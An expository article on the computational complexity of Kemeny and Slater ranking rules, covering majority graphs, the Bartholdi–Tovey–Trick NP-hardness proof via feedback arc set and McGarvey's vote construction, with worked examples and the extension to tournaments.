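# The computational complexity of Kemeny and Slater rankings: why a consensus is hard to find and hard to recognise

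## Kemeny and Slater rankings, and what it means for a ranking problem to be hard

The Kemeny rule and the Slater rule are methods for combining several rankings of the same candidates into a single ranking. They come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. Both rules select the ranking that disagrees as little as possible with the voters, but they measure disagreement differently. The Kemeny rule counts, for each pair of candidates, the voters who disagree with the ranking. The Slater rule counts the pairs on which the ranking disagrees with a majority of voters, regardless of the size of that majority.

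The candidates can be people standing for office, web pages or universities. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, mention search engines that merge the result lists of other engines, and biologists who merge inconsistent genetic maps. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) also sets out theoretical reasons to favour the Kemeny rule. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that it is the only rule that treats all candidates alike, respects pairwise majorities in a precise sense, and keeps any ranking on which two separate groups of voters agree when the groups merge. If each vote is a noisy copy of one true ranking, then under a simple model of the noise the Kemeny ranking is the one most likely to be the true ranking.

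Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard when the number of voters can grow without limit, which is strong evidence that no fast method works on every input. In July 2026, Peters, in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, and Madarasi, in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved that the problem is NP-hard even with three voters. Someone who is given a ranking and told that it is the Kemeny outcome also has, in general, no quick way to check the claim.

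### Votes, distances and majorities

A vote is one voter's ranking of all the candidates, without ties. The string *abcd* stands for the vote with *a* at the top and *d* at the bottom. The profile is the list of all the votes, and the same vote may occur in it several times.

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they order differently. The rankings *abc* and *bca* are at distance 2, because they differ in the order of *a* and *b* and in the order of *a* and *c*, but both place *b* before *c*. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one ranking into the other. With *m* candidates the distance runs from 0, for identical rankings, to *m*(*m* − 1)/2, for a ranking and its reverse.

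Kemeny (1959), in *Mathematics without Numbers*, proposed choosing a ranking with the smallest total distance to the votes. Such a ranking is called a Kemeny consensus, and a profile can have several. It is a median in the space of rankings, just as the median of data points on a number line is a point with the smallest total distance to them. Kemeny's own version allowed ties within rankings, but most later work, including all the proofs discussed here, uses strict rankings.

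The idea may be much older than 1959. Monjardet, in *"Mathématique Sociale" and Mathematics*, traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote in the eighteenth century about what to do when pairwise majorities contradict each other. Condorcet's key sentence is ambiguous, but on Monjardet's reading it recommends the ranking with the most support, meaning the number of agreements between the ranking and the voters, added up over all pairs. A voter either agrees or disagrees with a ranking on each pair, so with *n* voters, support and total distance add up to *n* times *m*(*m* − 1)/2. The ranking with the most support is therefore the one with the smallest total distance. In Monjardet's example, which has seven voters and four candidates, the two numbers add up to 42, and the best ranking has support 28 and total distance 14.

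How can majorities contradict each other? Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra give a small profile that shows it, with four candidates and the three votes *abcd*, *cadb* and *bcda*. Going through the six pairs one at a time:

| Pair | Majority prefers | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a* | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| *b*, *c* | *b* | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| *a*, *c* | *c* | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| *a*, *d* | *a* | 2 to 1 | 1 |
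| *b*, *d* | *b* | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| *c*, *d* | *c* | 3 to 0 | 3 |

The margin of *x* over *y* is the number of voters who rank *x* above *y* minus the number who rank *y* above *x*. The majority graph represents this table with one vertex for each candidate and an arc from the winner of each pair to the loser. Here arcs run from *a* to *b*, from *b* to *c*, and from *c* back to *a*, so the majorities form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is coherent. Candidate *d* is outside the cycle because it loses to every other candidate.

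Any ranking of the four candidates disagrees with at least one voter on each of the five pairs that split 2 to 1, so its total distance is at least 5. A ranking with a total of exactly 5 would have to side with the majority on all six pairs, which the cycle makes impossible. It must go against at least one of the three majorities in the cycle, and then two voters disagree with it on that pair instead of one. The lowest possible total is therefore 6, and three rankings reach it: *abcd*, *bcad* and *cabd*. For example, *abcd* is at distance 0 from the first vote and 3 from each of the others. The first voter's ranking is therefore a consensus, but the other two voters' rankings are not, since each has a total distance of 7.

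Patrick Slater's rule, from 1961, uses only the majority graph. An arc from *x* to *y* is backward in a ranking that places *y* above *x*, and a Slater consensus is a ranking with the fewest backward arcs. Mass (1995) describes the same procedure for paired comparisons, where the observed preferences may contain cycles and a researcher wants the linear order that reverses the fewest preferences. The smallest number of reversals is called Slater's *i*. In the four-candidate profile that number is 1, and the Slater consensuses are the same three rankings as before.

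### The cost of a ranking, arc by arc

The argument that produced the number 6 works for every profile. Write *N*(*x*, *y*) for the number of voters who rank *x* above *y*. For each pair of candidates take the smaller of *N*(*x*, *y*) and *N*(*y*, *x*), and let *B* be the sum of these minority counts over all pairs. Write *w*(*x*, *y*) for the margin on an arc from *x* to *y*. Then the total distance *K*(σ) between a ranking σ and the votes is

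$$K(\sigma) \;=\; B \;+\; \sum_{x \to y \text{ backward in } \sigma} w(x,y).$$

Madarasi proves the formula as a lemma, taking one pair at a time. Suppose *p* voters rank *x* above *y* and a smaller number *q* rank *y* above *x*, so the arc runs from *x* to *y*. If σ has *x* above *y*, *q* voters disagree with it, and the pair contributes *q* to the total. If σ has *y* above *x*, the pair contributes *p*, which equals *q* + (*p* − *q*), the minority count plus the margin. A tied pair contributes the same number in either order. Summing over all pairs gives the formula.

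Since *B* depends only on the profile, a ranking σ is a consensus exactly when it minimises the total margin of the backward arcs. The ranking *dcba* in the example makes five of the six arcs backward, with margins 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, so it has Kemeny score 5 + 7 = 12, twice the optimum. Adding two voters with exactly opposite votes does not change the set of consensuses, because together they raise *B* by one for every pair and leave every margin unchanged.

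Computer scientists already knew the remaining task as the minimum feedback arc set problem. A feedback arc set is a set of arcs whose removal leaves a directed graph without cycles. The backward arcs of a ranking always form one, because the remaining arcs all point down the ranking and so cannot form a cycle. Conversely, removing any feedback arc set leaves a graph without cycles, so its vertices can be ranked with every remaining arc pointing down. The backward arcs of this ranking all belong to the removed set, so their total weight is no greater than that of the set. Finding a Kemeny consensus is therefore equivalent to finding a feedback arc set of minimum total weight, with margins as weights. Finding a Slater consensus is the unweighted version.

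This translation turns votes into graphs. A hardness proof has to go the other way, from a designed graph to votes that produce it, and a construction by McGarvey makes that possible. The one restriction is that the margins must all be even if the number of voters is even and all odd if it is odd, because the two vote counts on each pair add up to the number of voters. With an odd number of voters, no margin can be zero, so there are no ties and the majority graph is a tournament, a directed graph with exactly one arc between every two vertices. With an even number of voters, some pairs can tie, and a tied pair has no arc. Peters describes the tournament case as much more challenging for hardness proofs, since the designer of the graph cannot leave any pair without an arc.

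When every arc has the same margin, the weights make no difference, and the Kemeny and Slater consensuses coincide. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra state this as an observation and use it to carry hardness results from one rule to the other. It holds with ties as well, because a tied pair costs the same in every ranking. For a profile of *n* voters in which every pair has the same positive margin Δ, Madarasi's version of the formula reads

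$$K(\sigma) \;=\; \frac{n-\Delta}{2}\binom{m}{2} \;+\; \Delta \cdot b(\sigma),$$

where *b*(σ) is the number of backward arcs. For three voters who split 2 to 1 on every pair, the cost is just the number of pairs plus the number of backward arcs. Equal margins are sufficient for the two rules to agree, but they are not necessary. In the four-candidate profile one arc has margin 3 and the rest have margin 1, and the rules agree anyway, because the heavy arc lies outside the cycle.

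### Where the two rules part

Kemeny and Slater rankings can differ with only three candidates. Let two voters cast *abc*, four cast *bca* and three cast *cab*. Then *a* beats *b* by 5 to 4, *b* beats *c* by 6 to 3, and *c* beats *a* by 7 to 2. The majorities again form a cycle, with margins 1, 3 and 5. The minority counts add up to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, and the six possible rankings score as follows.

| Ranking | Backward arcs | Number of backward arcs | Their total margin | Total distance to the votes |
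|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bca* | *a*→*b* | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| *cab* | *b*→*c* | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| *cba* | *a*→*b*, *b*→*c* | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| *abc* | *c*→*a* | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| *bac* | *a*→*b*, *c*→*a* | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| *acb* | *b*→*c*, *c*→*a* | 2 | 8 | 17 |

The only Kemeny consensus is *bca*, which breaks the cycle by going against its narrowest majority. The Slater consensuses are *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, so any candidate can come first under the Slater rule. The ranking *cba* goes against two majorities and *abc* against only one, but *cba* is better by the Kemeny measure because its two majorities are narrow and the one *abc* goes against is wide.

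With three candidates, the disagreement cannot get any worse than this. A Kemeny consensus breaks a three-way cycle by reversing a single arc, so it is also a Slater consensus. This no longer holds in general with four or more candidates. *Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule* (Klamler 2003) gives a profile of nine voters in which the candidate at the top of the only Slater consensus is at the bottom of the only Kemeny consensus. Three voters cast *abcd*, two cast *cbda*, two cast *dabc*, one casts *bcda* and one casts *dcba*. Candidate *a* beats *b* and *c* by a margin of 1 each and loses to *d* by 3, while *b* beats *c*, *b* beats *d* and *c* beats *d*, all by 3. The ranking *abcd* has a single backward arc, from *d* to *a*, and no other ranking has so few, but that arc has a margin of 3. Moving *a* to the bottom makes two arcs backward instead, with a total margin of only 2.

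Klamler proves that such profiles exist for every number of candidates from four upwards, and that the Slater loser can also be the Kemeny winner. So although the two rules lead to closely related computational problems, they can produce opposite results in a real election. A hardness proof for one rule carries over to the other only where the margins allow it.

### Easy problems, hard problems and the translations between them

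Fifteen candidates can be ranked in 1,307,674,368,000 ways, and with a few more candidates, trying every ranking becomes hopeless. The number of possible rankings does not by itself make the problem hard. Fifteen numbers can be ordered in just as many ways, but any computer sorts them instantly because sorting does not require checking every order. Calling a problem hard means claiming that no such shortcut exists, and complexity theory tries to make such claims precise.

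The theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions and measures how the running time grows with the size of the input. An algorithm is polynomial if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that polynomial algorithms can answer. One example is whether a directed graph is free of cycles, which an algorithm can decide by repeatedly deleting vertices that have no incoming arc. If this deletes the whole graph, there was no cycle, and if at some point every remaining vertex has an incoming arc, there is one. A Kemeny or Slater consensus is easy to find when the majority graph has no cycle, because the order of deletion is then a ranking with no backward arcs, which makes it a consensus under both rules.

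The class NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Brandt and colleagues use the example of a Hamiltonian cycle, a cycle that passes through every vertex of a graph exactly once. Finding one may take very long, but anyone who has found one can prove that it exists by writing it down. The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have such proofs. Whether a graph has *no* Hamiltonian cycle is a question in coNP, because writing down a Hamiltonian cycle proves that the answer is "no". Nobody knows what a short proof of "yes" would look like for this question. Every question in P belongs to both classes. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than NP and that NP and coNP are different, but nobody has proved either.

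Complexity theorists compare two problems by translating one into the other. A many-one reduction turns each instance of problem X, in polynomial time, into an instance of problem Y with the same answer. For example, in a graph with *n* vertices, a vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge, and an independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. A set of vertices is a vertex cover exactly when the remaining vertices form an independent set. So the question "is there a vertex cover with at most *k* vertices?" becomes "is there an independent set with at least *n* − *k* vertices?" An algorithm for Y, combined with the translation, also solves X, so Y is at least as hard as X, up to polynomial factors. To show that a ranking problem is hard, one therefore translates instances of a problem already known to be hard into votes.

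A Turing reduction is more permissive because it can call a solver for Y many times and use the answers in any way. For example, it can decide whether a graph has no Hamiltonian cycle by calling a solver once to find out whether the graph has one, then reversing the answer. The same method works for every problem in NP or coNP, so Turing reductions do not distinguish between the two classes. That distinction matters for the problem of recognising a consensus. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra point out that Hudry, who had conjectured that this problem is coNP-complete, worked with Turing reductions, and that many-one reductions give stronger results. Below, "complete" always refers to many-one reductions.

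A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle is NP-complete, and deciding whether it has none is coNP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP, and so prove that P and NP are equal. An NP-completeness proof is therefore evidence against a fast algorithm, though it does not rule one out. It also concerns the worst case over all inputs, so many individual profiles may still be easy.

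One more class is necessary, the less familiar $\Theta_2^p$ (pronounced Theta-2-p), also described as parallel access to NP. It contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle, a black box that answers any question in NP in a single step, if the algorithm submits all its questions in one batch before it sees any answer. *Computational Social Choice and Computational Complexity* (2017) gives the example of deciding whether the number of satisfiable formulas in a list is odd. (A logical formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true.) The algorithm asks about all the formulas at once and checks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. An equivalent definition lets the algorithm wait for each answer before it chooses the next question, but allows only logarithmically many questions. *The Gallai Vertex Problem is $\Theta_2^p$-Complete*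 (2026) credits the proof that the two definitions match to Hemachandra and, independently, to Köbler, Schöning and Wagner. The class contains both NP and coNP, and probably other problems too.

### Three questions about a consensus

The ranking problem splits into three yes-or-no questions:

- The score problem: given a profile and a number *k*, does some ranking have a cost of at most *k*?
- Consensus recognition: given a profile and a ranking, is the ranking a consensus?
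- The winner problem: given a profile and a candidate, does some consensus have the candidate in first place?

Each has a Kemeny version, where cost means total distance to the votes, and a Slater version, where it means the number of backward arcs.

A fast method for computing a consensus would solve all three problems. The score of the computed ranking is the optimum, which answers the score problem. A given ranking is a consensus exactly when it has the same score. For the winner problem, we can compute a consensus of the other candidates, put the candidate in question on top, and check whether the resulting ranking has the optimal score. In this loose sense, that of Turing reductions, either all three problems can be solved quickly or none can. They differ in what could prove an answer.

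A ranking with a score of at most *k* proves that the answer to the score problem is "yes". We can compute its score from the votes and compare it with *k* in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

A better ranking is proof that a given ranking is not a consensus. In the four-candidate profile, *abcd* has a Kemeny score of 6 and *cadb* a score of 7, so *cadb* is not a consensus. Because such a proof is short and easy to check, the recognition problem is in coNP. Proving that *abcd* is a consensus requires showing that none of the other 23 rankings has a lower score. There is a short argument for this small profile, since every ranking must disagree with at least 5 minority preferences and the majority cycle adds at least 1 to the score. In larger majority graphs, cycles overlap and share arcs, and the sum of what they force may fall short of the true minimum. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra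 proved that recognition is coNP-complete, so no kind of short argument can cover every case unless NP equals coNP.

Neither a yes nor a no answer to the winner problem has an obvious proof. A ranking with *a* on top shows that *a* can come first only if the ranking is proved optimal, and optimality is hard to prove. Showing that *a* cannot come first requires an argument about every ranking with *a* on top. We can answer the question by comparing the lowest cost of any ranking with the lowest cost of a ranking that puts *a* first. If the two are equal, *a* can win. In the four-candidate profile, the lowest cost is 6 overall, and also 6 with *a*, *b* or *c* on top. With *d* on top it rises by 5 to 11, because all three arcs into *d* become backward and the cycle among the others still contributes 1.

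One batch of questions to an NP oracle is enough to find both values. With *n* voters no ranking costs more than *n* times *m*(*m* − 1)/2, so it is feasible to ask, for every *k* up to that limit, whether some ranking costs at most *k* and whether some ranking with *a* on top does. The smallest *k* with a "yes" in each series is the corresponding value. This puts the winner problem in $\Theta_2^p$. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) describes the same procedure for the Slater rule, where the questions concern the size of the smallest feedback arc set. It also describes a binary search, which needs only logarithmically many questions, but each question depends on the previous answer. Comparing optimal values is typical of the hardest problems in the class. Another of these, listed in *The Complexity of Computing Minimal Unidirectional Covering Sets*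 (2009), is whether the smallest vertex covers of two given graphs have the same size. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved in 2005 that the Kemeny winner problem is $\Theta_2^p$-complete. So unless NP equals coNP, there is no general form of short proof either that a candidate can come first or that it cannot.

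## Reducing feedback arc set to the Kemeny score

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) gave the first hardness proof for the Kemeny rule in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*. Their short proof starts from a directed graph whose smallest feedback arc set is hard to find and constructs votes that have this graph as their majority graph. Anyone who could compute the Kemeny score of those votes could then work out the size of the smallest feedback arc set. Brandt and colleagues also credit Olivier Hudry, who obtained the result in the same year.

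Bartholdi and colleagues proposed a class of "impracticality theorems", according to which any fair voting scheme must sometimes require excessive computation. Young and Levenglick's theorem connects the Kemeny rule to this idea by showing that it is the only rule with a certain list of fairness properties. Because the Kemeny rule is hard to compute, no voting method can have all of those properties and also be fast, unless P equals NP.

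The proof has four steps: show that the score problem is in NP, choose a source problem, build the votes and set the threshold.

The previous section showed that the problem is in NP, because a ranking with a low enough score proves a "yes" answer. Checking the score takes *n* × *m*(*m* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* voters and *m* candidates, or 48 for eight voters and four candidates. The other three steps show that the problem is also NP-hard.

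### The source problem

The reduction starts from feedback arc set, the problem of deciding, given a directed graph and a number *k*, whether removing at most *k* arcs can eliminate all cycles. The graph must not contain two opposite arcs between the same vertices, because a majority cannot prefer *a* to *b* and also *b* to *a*.

Feedback arc set was one of 21 problems in a 1972 paper that extended NP-completeness from logic to combinatorics. Karp (2010), in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, recalls that the paper was prompted by Stephen Cook's proof, a year earlier, that satisfiability is NP-complete, and that most of the reductions were easy to find. The reduction to feedback arc set starts from vertex cover, which asks whether at most *k* vertices of an undirected graph can touch all its edges. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra write out the construction.

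The construction starts with an undirected graph with *p* vertices and *q* edges. It replaces each vertex *v* with two vertices, *v* and *v′*, and adds an arc from *v* to *v′*. For each edge *vw*, it adds an arc from *v′* to *w* and an arc from *w′* to *v*. The new graph has 2*p* vertices and *p* + 2*q* arcs. We call the arcs from *v* to *v′* vertex arcs and the others edge arcs. No two arcs are opposite, because every edge arc leads from a primed vertex to the unprimed copy of a different original vertex.

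The construction works because the vertex arc of *v* is the only arc that leaves *v* and the only arc that enters *v′*, so every cycle that visits either copy must use it. Removing this arc destroys all of those cycles, much as adding *v* to a vertex cover covers all the edges at *v*.

Suppose first that *X* is a vertex cover of the original graph. Then the vertex arcs of the vertices in *X* form a feedback arc set with as many arcs as *X* has vertices. Any cycle in the directed graph alternates between vertex arcs and edge arcs, so it contains a path *v* → *v′* → *w* → *w′*. The middle arc exists only because *vw* is an edge. Since *X* covers that edge, it contains *v* or *w*, so removing the vertex arcs of *X* breaks the cycle.

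For the converse, suppose that *F* is a feedback arc set. Any cycle that uses an edge arc *v′* → *w* must continue along the vertex arc *w* → *w′*, the only arc out of *w*. So we can replace each edge arc *v′* → *w* in *F* with *w* → *w′*, and the new set still breaks every cycle. It contains only vertex arcs and is no larger than *F*. Each edge *vw* of the original graph gives a cycle *v* → *v′* → *w* → *w′* → *v*, whose only vertex arcs are those of *v* and *w*. The new set contains at least one of them, so the vertices whose arcs it contains form a vertex cover.

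The replacement can make the set smaller. In a path *u*–*v*–*w*, removing the two edge arcs *u′* → *v* and *w′* → *v* breaks all cycles. Both are replaced by the same vertex arc *v* → *v′*, so the new set has only one arc, and the corresponding cover is {*v*}.

A smallest vertex cover and a smallest feedback arc set therefore have the same size, so the two questions have the same answer for every *k*. Since vertex cover is NP-complete, feedback arc set is NP-hard.

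### Two votes for each arc

The next step is to find voters whose majority graph is the given directed graph. The method comes from *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953), which showed that simple majority decision can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences. *Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai, 2004) states the theorem for every asymmetric relation on a finite set of candidates, so some pairs may have no arc.

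The construction uses two votes for each arc. Fix any order of the candidates, say alphabetical. For an arc from *a* to *b*:

- one voter ranks *a* first and *b* second, followed by all the other candidates in the fixed order;
- another voter ranks all the other candidates first, in the reverse of the fixed order, and then *a* and *b* in the last two places.

Both voters prefer *a* to *b*, but they disagree on every other pair. The first voter ranks *a* and *b* above all the other candidates, the second ranks them below, and the two voters rank the other candidates in opposite orders. Together, their votes add 2 to the margin of *a* over *b* and cancel on every other pair. Adding two such voters for each arc gives a profile in which every arc of the graph has margin 2 and every pair without an arc is tied.

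Another way to see the construction is to start with two voters whose rankings are exact opposites, then let one of them swap two neighbouring candidates. Before the swap, the two votes have no effect on the margins or the Kemeny consensus, but they can change the result under some other voting rules. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) discusses an axiom, Neutral Reversal, under which adding two opposite votes never changes the result. Every rule that depends only on the margins satisfies it, but plurality voting, which counts only first places, does not. Ding and colleagues concede that one might object to the axiom on the grounds that two opposite votes together favour the candidates in the middle over the polarising ones at the ends.

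Debord (1987), in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées*, extended the method from majority graphs to margins of any size. The margins must all have the same parity, as noted earlier, and this is the only restriction, according to *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022). Even margins can be produced by repeating the pair of votes for each arc, so that a margin of 6 takes three pairs. For odd margins, the construction starts with a single arbitrary vote, which creates a margin of 1 between every two candidates, in one direction or the other. These margins always differ from the desired ones by an even number, so further pairs of votes can make up the difference.

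A cycle from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a*, with all margins equal to 1, shows how this works. The single vote *abc* gives the right margins for *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, but it ranks *a* over *c*, and the cycle requires *c* over *a*. Adding the pair of votes for the arc from *c* to *a*, which are *cab* and *bca*, corrects this. The three votes together are the standard textbook example of Condorcet's paradox.

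The method uses more voters than necessary. For even margins, the number of voters is the sum of all the margins. Brandt and colleagues give an example with five candidates in which the six nonzero margins add up to 28, but 16 voters are enough to produce them. They also note that a table of margins can be exponentially shorter than any profile that produces it. For example, a margin of one billion takes ten digits to write down but requires at least a billion voters. A reduction has to write out all the votes in polynomial time, so it can use only margins that are not too large. This is not a problem in the proof by Bartholdi and colleagues, because every margin there is 0 or 2.

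### The threshold

It remains to translate the number *k*. Let the directed graph have *m* vertices and *r* arcs, so that there are *m* candidates and 2*r* voters. A pair with an arc splits the voters *r* + 1 to *r* − 1, and a tied pair splits them *r* to *r*. The minority counts therefore add up to

$$B \;=\; r(r-1) + r\left(\binom{m}{2}-r\right) \;=\; r\left(\binom{m}{2}-1\right).$$

The cost formula from the previous section makes the total distance of a ranking σ equal to *B* plus twice the number of its backward arcs. So some ranking has a total distance of at most

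$$B + 2k \;=\; r\left(\binom{m}{2}-1\right) + 2k$$

exactly when some ranking has at most *k* backward arcs. By the equivalence between rankings and feedback arc sets, that is the same as having a feedback arc set with at most *k* arcs. The votes and the threshold are both easy to compute from the graph, which completes the reduction. The Kemeny score problem is NP-complete.

Running the two reductions in sequence turns an undirected graph with *p* vertices and *q* edges into an election with 2*p* candidates and 2*p* + 4*q* voters. The Petersen graph, which has 10 vertices and 15 edges, gives 20 candidates, 40 arcs and 80 voters. The constant *B* is 40 × 189 = 7,560. If the best ranking has a total distance of 7,572, then the smallest vertex cover has (7,572 − 7,560)/2 = 6 vertices. Replacing each edge arc among the ranking's backward arcs with the vertex arc that follows it leaves only vertex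 arcs, and the corresponding vertices form a cover.

### One edge, eight votes

The smallest interesting case is a graph with two vertices, *v* and *w*, and one edge between them. Its smallest vertex cover has one vertex. The first reduction turns it into the directed cycle *v* → *v′* → *w* → *w′* → *v*. If we rename these four vertices *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the arcs run from *a* to *b*, from *b* to *c*, from *c* to *d* and from *d* to *a*. With the other candidates in alphabetical order, the eight votes are:

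| Arc | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| *a* → *b* | *abcd* | *dcab* |
| *b* → *c* | *bcad* | *dabc* |
| *c* → *d* | *cdab* | *bacd* |
| *d* → *a* | *dabc* | *cbda* |

The vote *dabc* occurs twice because two different arcs produce it. Across all eight votes, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *d* beats *a*, each by 5 to 3. The remaining pairs, *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*, are tied 4 to 4. The minority counts add up to 4 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 20.

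No ranking can agree with all four arcs of a cycle, so every ranking has at least one backward arc and a total distance of at least 22. The ranking *abcd* reaches this bound, since its distances to the eight votes, row by row in the table, are 0, 5, 2, 3, 4, 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 22. For *k* = 0 the threshold is 20 and the answer is correctly "no", because an empty set of vertices does not cover the edge. For *k* = 1 the threshold is 22 and the answer is "yes".

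Four rankings have a total distance of 22: *abcd*, *bcda*, *cdab* and *dabc*. Each has a different arc of the cycle as its backward arc. In *bcda* it is the arc from *a* to *b*, which is the vertex arc of *v*, and in *dabc* it is the vertex arc of *w*. These two rankings give the two smallest covers, {*v*} and {*w*}, directly. The other two need the replacement step because their backward arcs are edge arcs. In *abcd*, this step replaces the arc from *d* to *a* with the one from *a* to *b*, which gives the cover {*v*}.

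The four candidates are symmetric in the majority graph but not in the votes. Candidate *d* has three first places, *b* and *c* have two each, and *a* has one, so *d* would win a plurality election. This asymmetry comes entirely from the alphabetical order we used to complete the votes. It does not affect the Kemeny outcome, in which any of the four can come first.

### Near-ties, growing electorates and even margins

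In the elections that this proof produces, every pair of candidates is tied or has a margin of only two votes, so all rankings have almost the same score. In the one-edge example, the 24 rankings all score 22, 24 or 26. In the election built from the Petersen graph, the best ranking scores 7,572. The worst, which is the reverse of the best, has 34 backward arcs and scores 7,628, so every ranking is within one per cent of the optimum. The proof shows that an optimal ranking is hard to find, but gives no reason to think that a nearly optimal one is. Brandt and colleagues report that an algorithm by Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum in polynomial time, although they regard it as too slow for practical use.

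The number of voters is a more serious limitation. It is twice the number of arcs, so it grows with the graph. For example, an undirected graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges requires 1,400 voters. A committee of five may have to rank hundreds of job applicants, and the proof does not show whether this is hard with so few voters. Later reductions from the same source problem need only four voters.

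The proof also covers only even numbers of voters, which Peters attributes to giving every arc a margin of 2. A source graph usually has many pairs of vertices with no arc between them. These pairs require majority ties, which an odd number of voters cannot produce.

For the Kemeny rule, there is a simple way around this if the number of voters may grow. Make *t* copies of the whole profile and add one arbitrary vote. The extra vote breaks all the ties and adds at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 to the total distance of any ranking, while each backward arc of the original graph adds 2*t*. If 2*t* is larger than *m*(*m* − 1)/2, the extra vote cannot offset an additional backward arc. So there is a feedback arc set with at most *k* arcs exactly when some ranking has a total distance of at most *t*(*B* + 2*k*) + *m*(*m* − 1)/2. In the one-edge example, *t* = 4 is enough, which makes 33 voters. The Kemeny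 score problem is therefore NP-hard for odd numbers of voters too, as long as their number is not limited.

The original votes are enough to prove that the Slater score problem is NP-hard when majority ties are allowed, because all the arcs have equal margins and the Kemeny and Slater rules then agree. Removing the ties with an extra vote does not work for the Slater rule, though. The extra vote turns every tie into an arc with margin 1, which the Slater rule counts as much as an arc with margin 2*t*. These new arcs can outnumber the original ones and decide which ranking is best. A proof for the Slater rule without ties has to show that feedback arc set remains hard on tournaments.

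## Removing ties by filling a graph up to a tournament

Karp's reduction turns the Petersen graph into a directed graph with 20 vertices and 40 arcs. A tournament on 20 vertices has 190 arcs, so a proof that the Slater rule is hard without majority ties has to assign a direction to each of the 150 missing arcs. The directed graph's smallest feedback arc set has only six arcs, and the 150 new arcs could easily add many more than that to the tournament's.

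Adding even one arc can change the size of the smallest feedback arc set. The graph with arcs from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c* has no cycle. Adding an arc from *a* to *c* does not create one, but adding an arc from *c* to *a* does. If we take a ranking with the fewest backward arcs and point every missing arc from the higher-ranked vertex to the lower-ranked one, the smallest feedback arc set always keeps its size. However, a reduction cannot use this filling, because finding such a ranking is the problem in question.

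It was also not obvious that the problem stays hard on tournaments. Bang-Jensen and Thomassen (1992), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for the 2-Path Problem for Semicomplete Digraphs*, pointed out that the Hamiltonian cycle problem is easy for tournaments, and that few natural NP-complete problems on them were known. They proved that finding the smallest set of *vertices* that meets every cycle of a tournament is NP-complete, and conjectured the same for arcs.

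Their proof for vertices does not extend to arcs. It starts from an undirected graph *G* and builds a tournament in which all arcs follow a single order, except for one reversed arc per edge of *G*. Each reversed arc lies on a cycle of length three, and we can choose these cycles so that no two share an arc. The smallest feedback arc set therefore has as many arcs as *G* has edges, which makes its size easy to compute.

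The conjecture remained open for 13 years. Ailon, Charikar and Newman came close to proving it in 2005 with a reduction that orients the missing arcs at random. Alon's *Ranking tournaments* (2006) replaced the random arcs with explicit ones and proved the conjecture. Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo independently found a similar proof in *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments* (2007). All three proofs make many copies of each vertex and add the missing arcs as evenly as possible.

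### Copies make the original arcs count for more

Let *D* be the source graph, with *m* vertices and *r* arcs, and write *f*(*D*) for the size of its smallest feedback arc set. The construction replaces each vertex with a block of *t* copies, and each arc from *u* to *v* with *t*² arcs, one from every copy of *u* to every copy of *v*. The smallest feedback arc set of the new graph has *t*² *f*(*D*) arcs.

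At most *t*² *f*(*D*) backward arcs are needed, because we can take the best ranking of *D* and replace each vertex with its block, which turns each backward arc of *D* into *t*² backward arcs. To show that at least this many are needed, we pick one copy from each block in any ranking of the copies. The chosen copies form a duplicate of *D*, so at least *f*(*D*) of the arcs between them are backward. Summing over all *t*^*m* possible selections gives at least *t*^*m* *f*(*D*) backward arcs, counted with repetitions. Each arc occurs in *t*^(*m*−2) selections, since its two ends are fixed and the other *m* − 2 choices are free. Dividing gives at least *t*² *f*(*D*) different backward arcs.

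For example, when *t* = 2, the four-cycle from the previous section becomes a graph with 8 vertices and 16 arcs, and its smallest feedback arc set grows from 1 arc to 4.

### An even filling adds a known amount

The enlarged graph still has gaps, between blocks whose original vertices have no arc and also inside each block. Suppose we fill them with *F* arcs in such a way that every ranking gets about half of the new arcs wrong. More precisely, suppose that in every ranking the number of backward arcs among them lies within *E* of *F*/2. The resulting tournament *T* then satisfies

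$$\left|\,f(T) - t^2 f(D) - \tfrac{F}{2}\,\right| \;\le\; E.$$

If *E* is less than *t*²/2, we can recover *f*(*D*) from *f*(*T*) by subtracting *F*/2, dividing by *t*² and rounding to the nearest whole number. For the yes-or-no version, *D* has a feedback arc set with at most *k* arcs exactly when *T* has one with at most *t*²(*k* + 1/2) + *F*/2 arcs.

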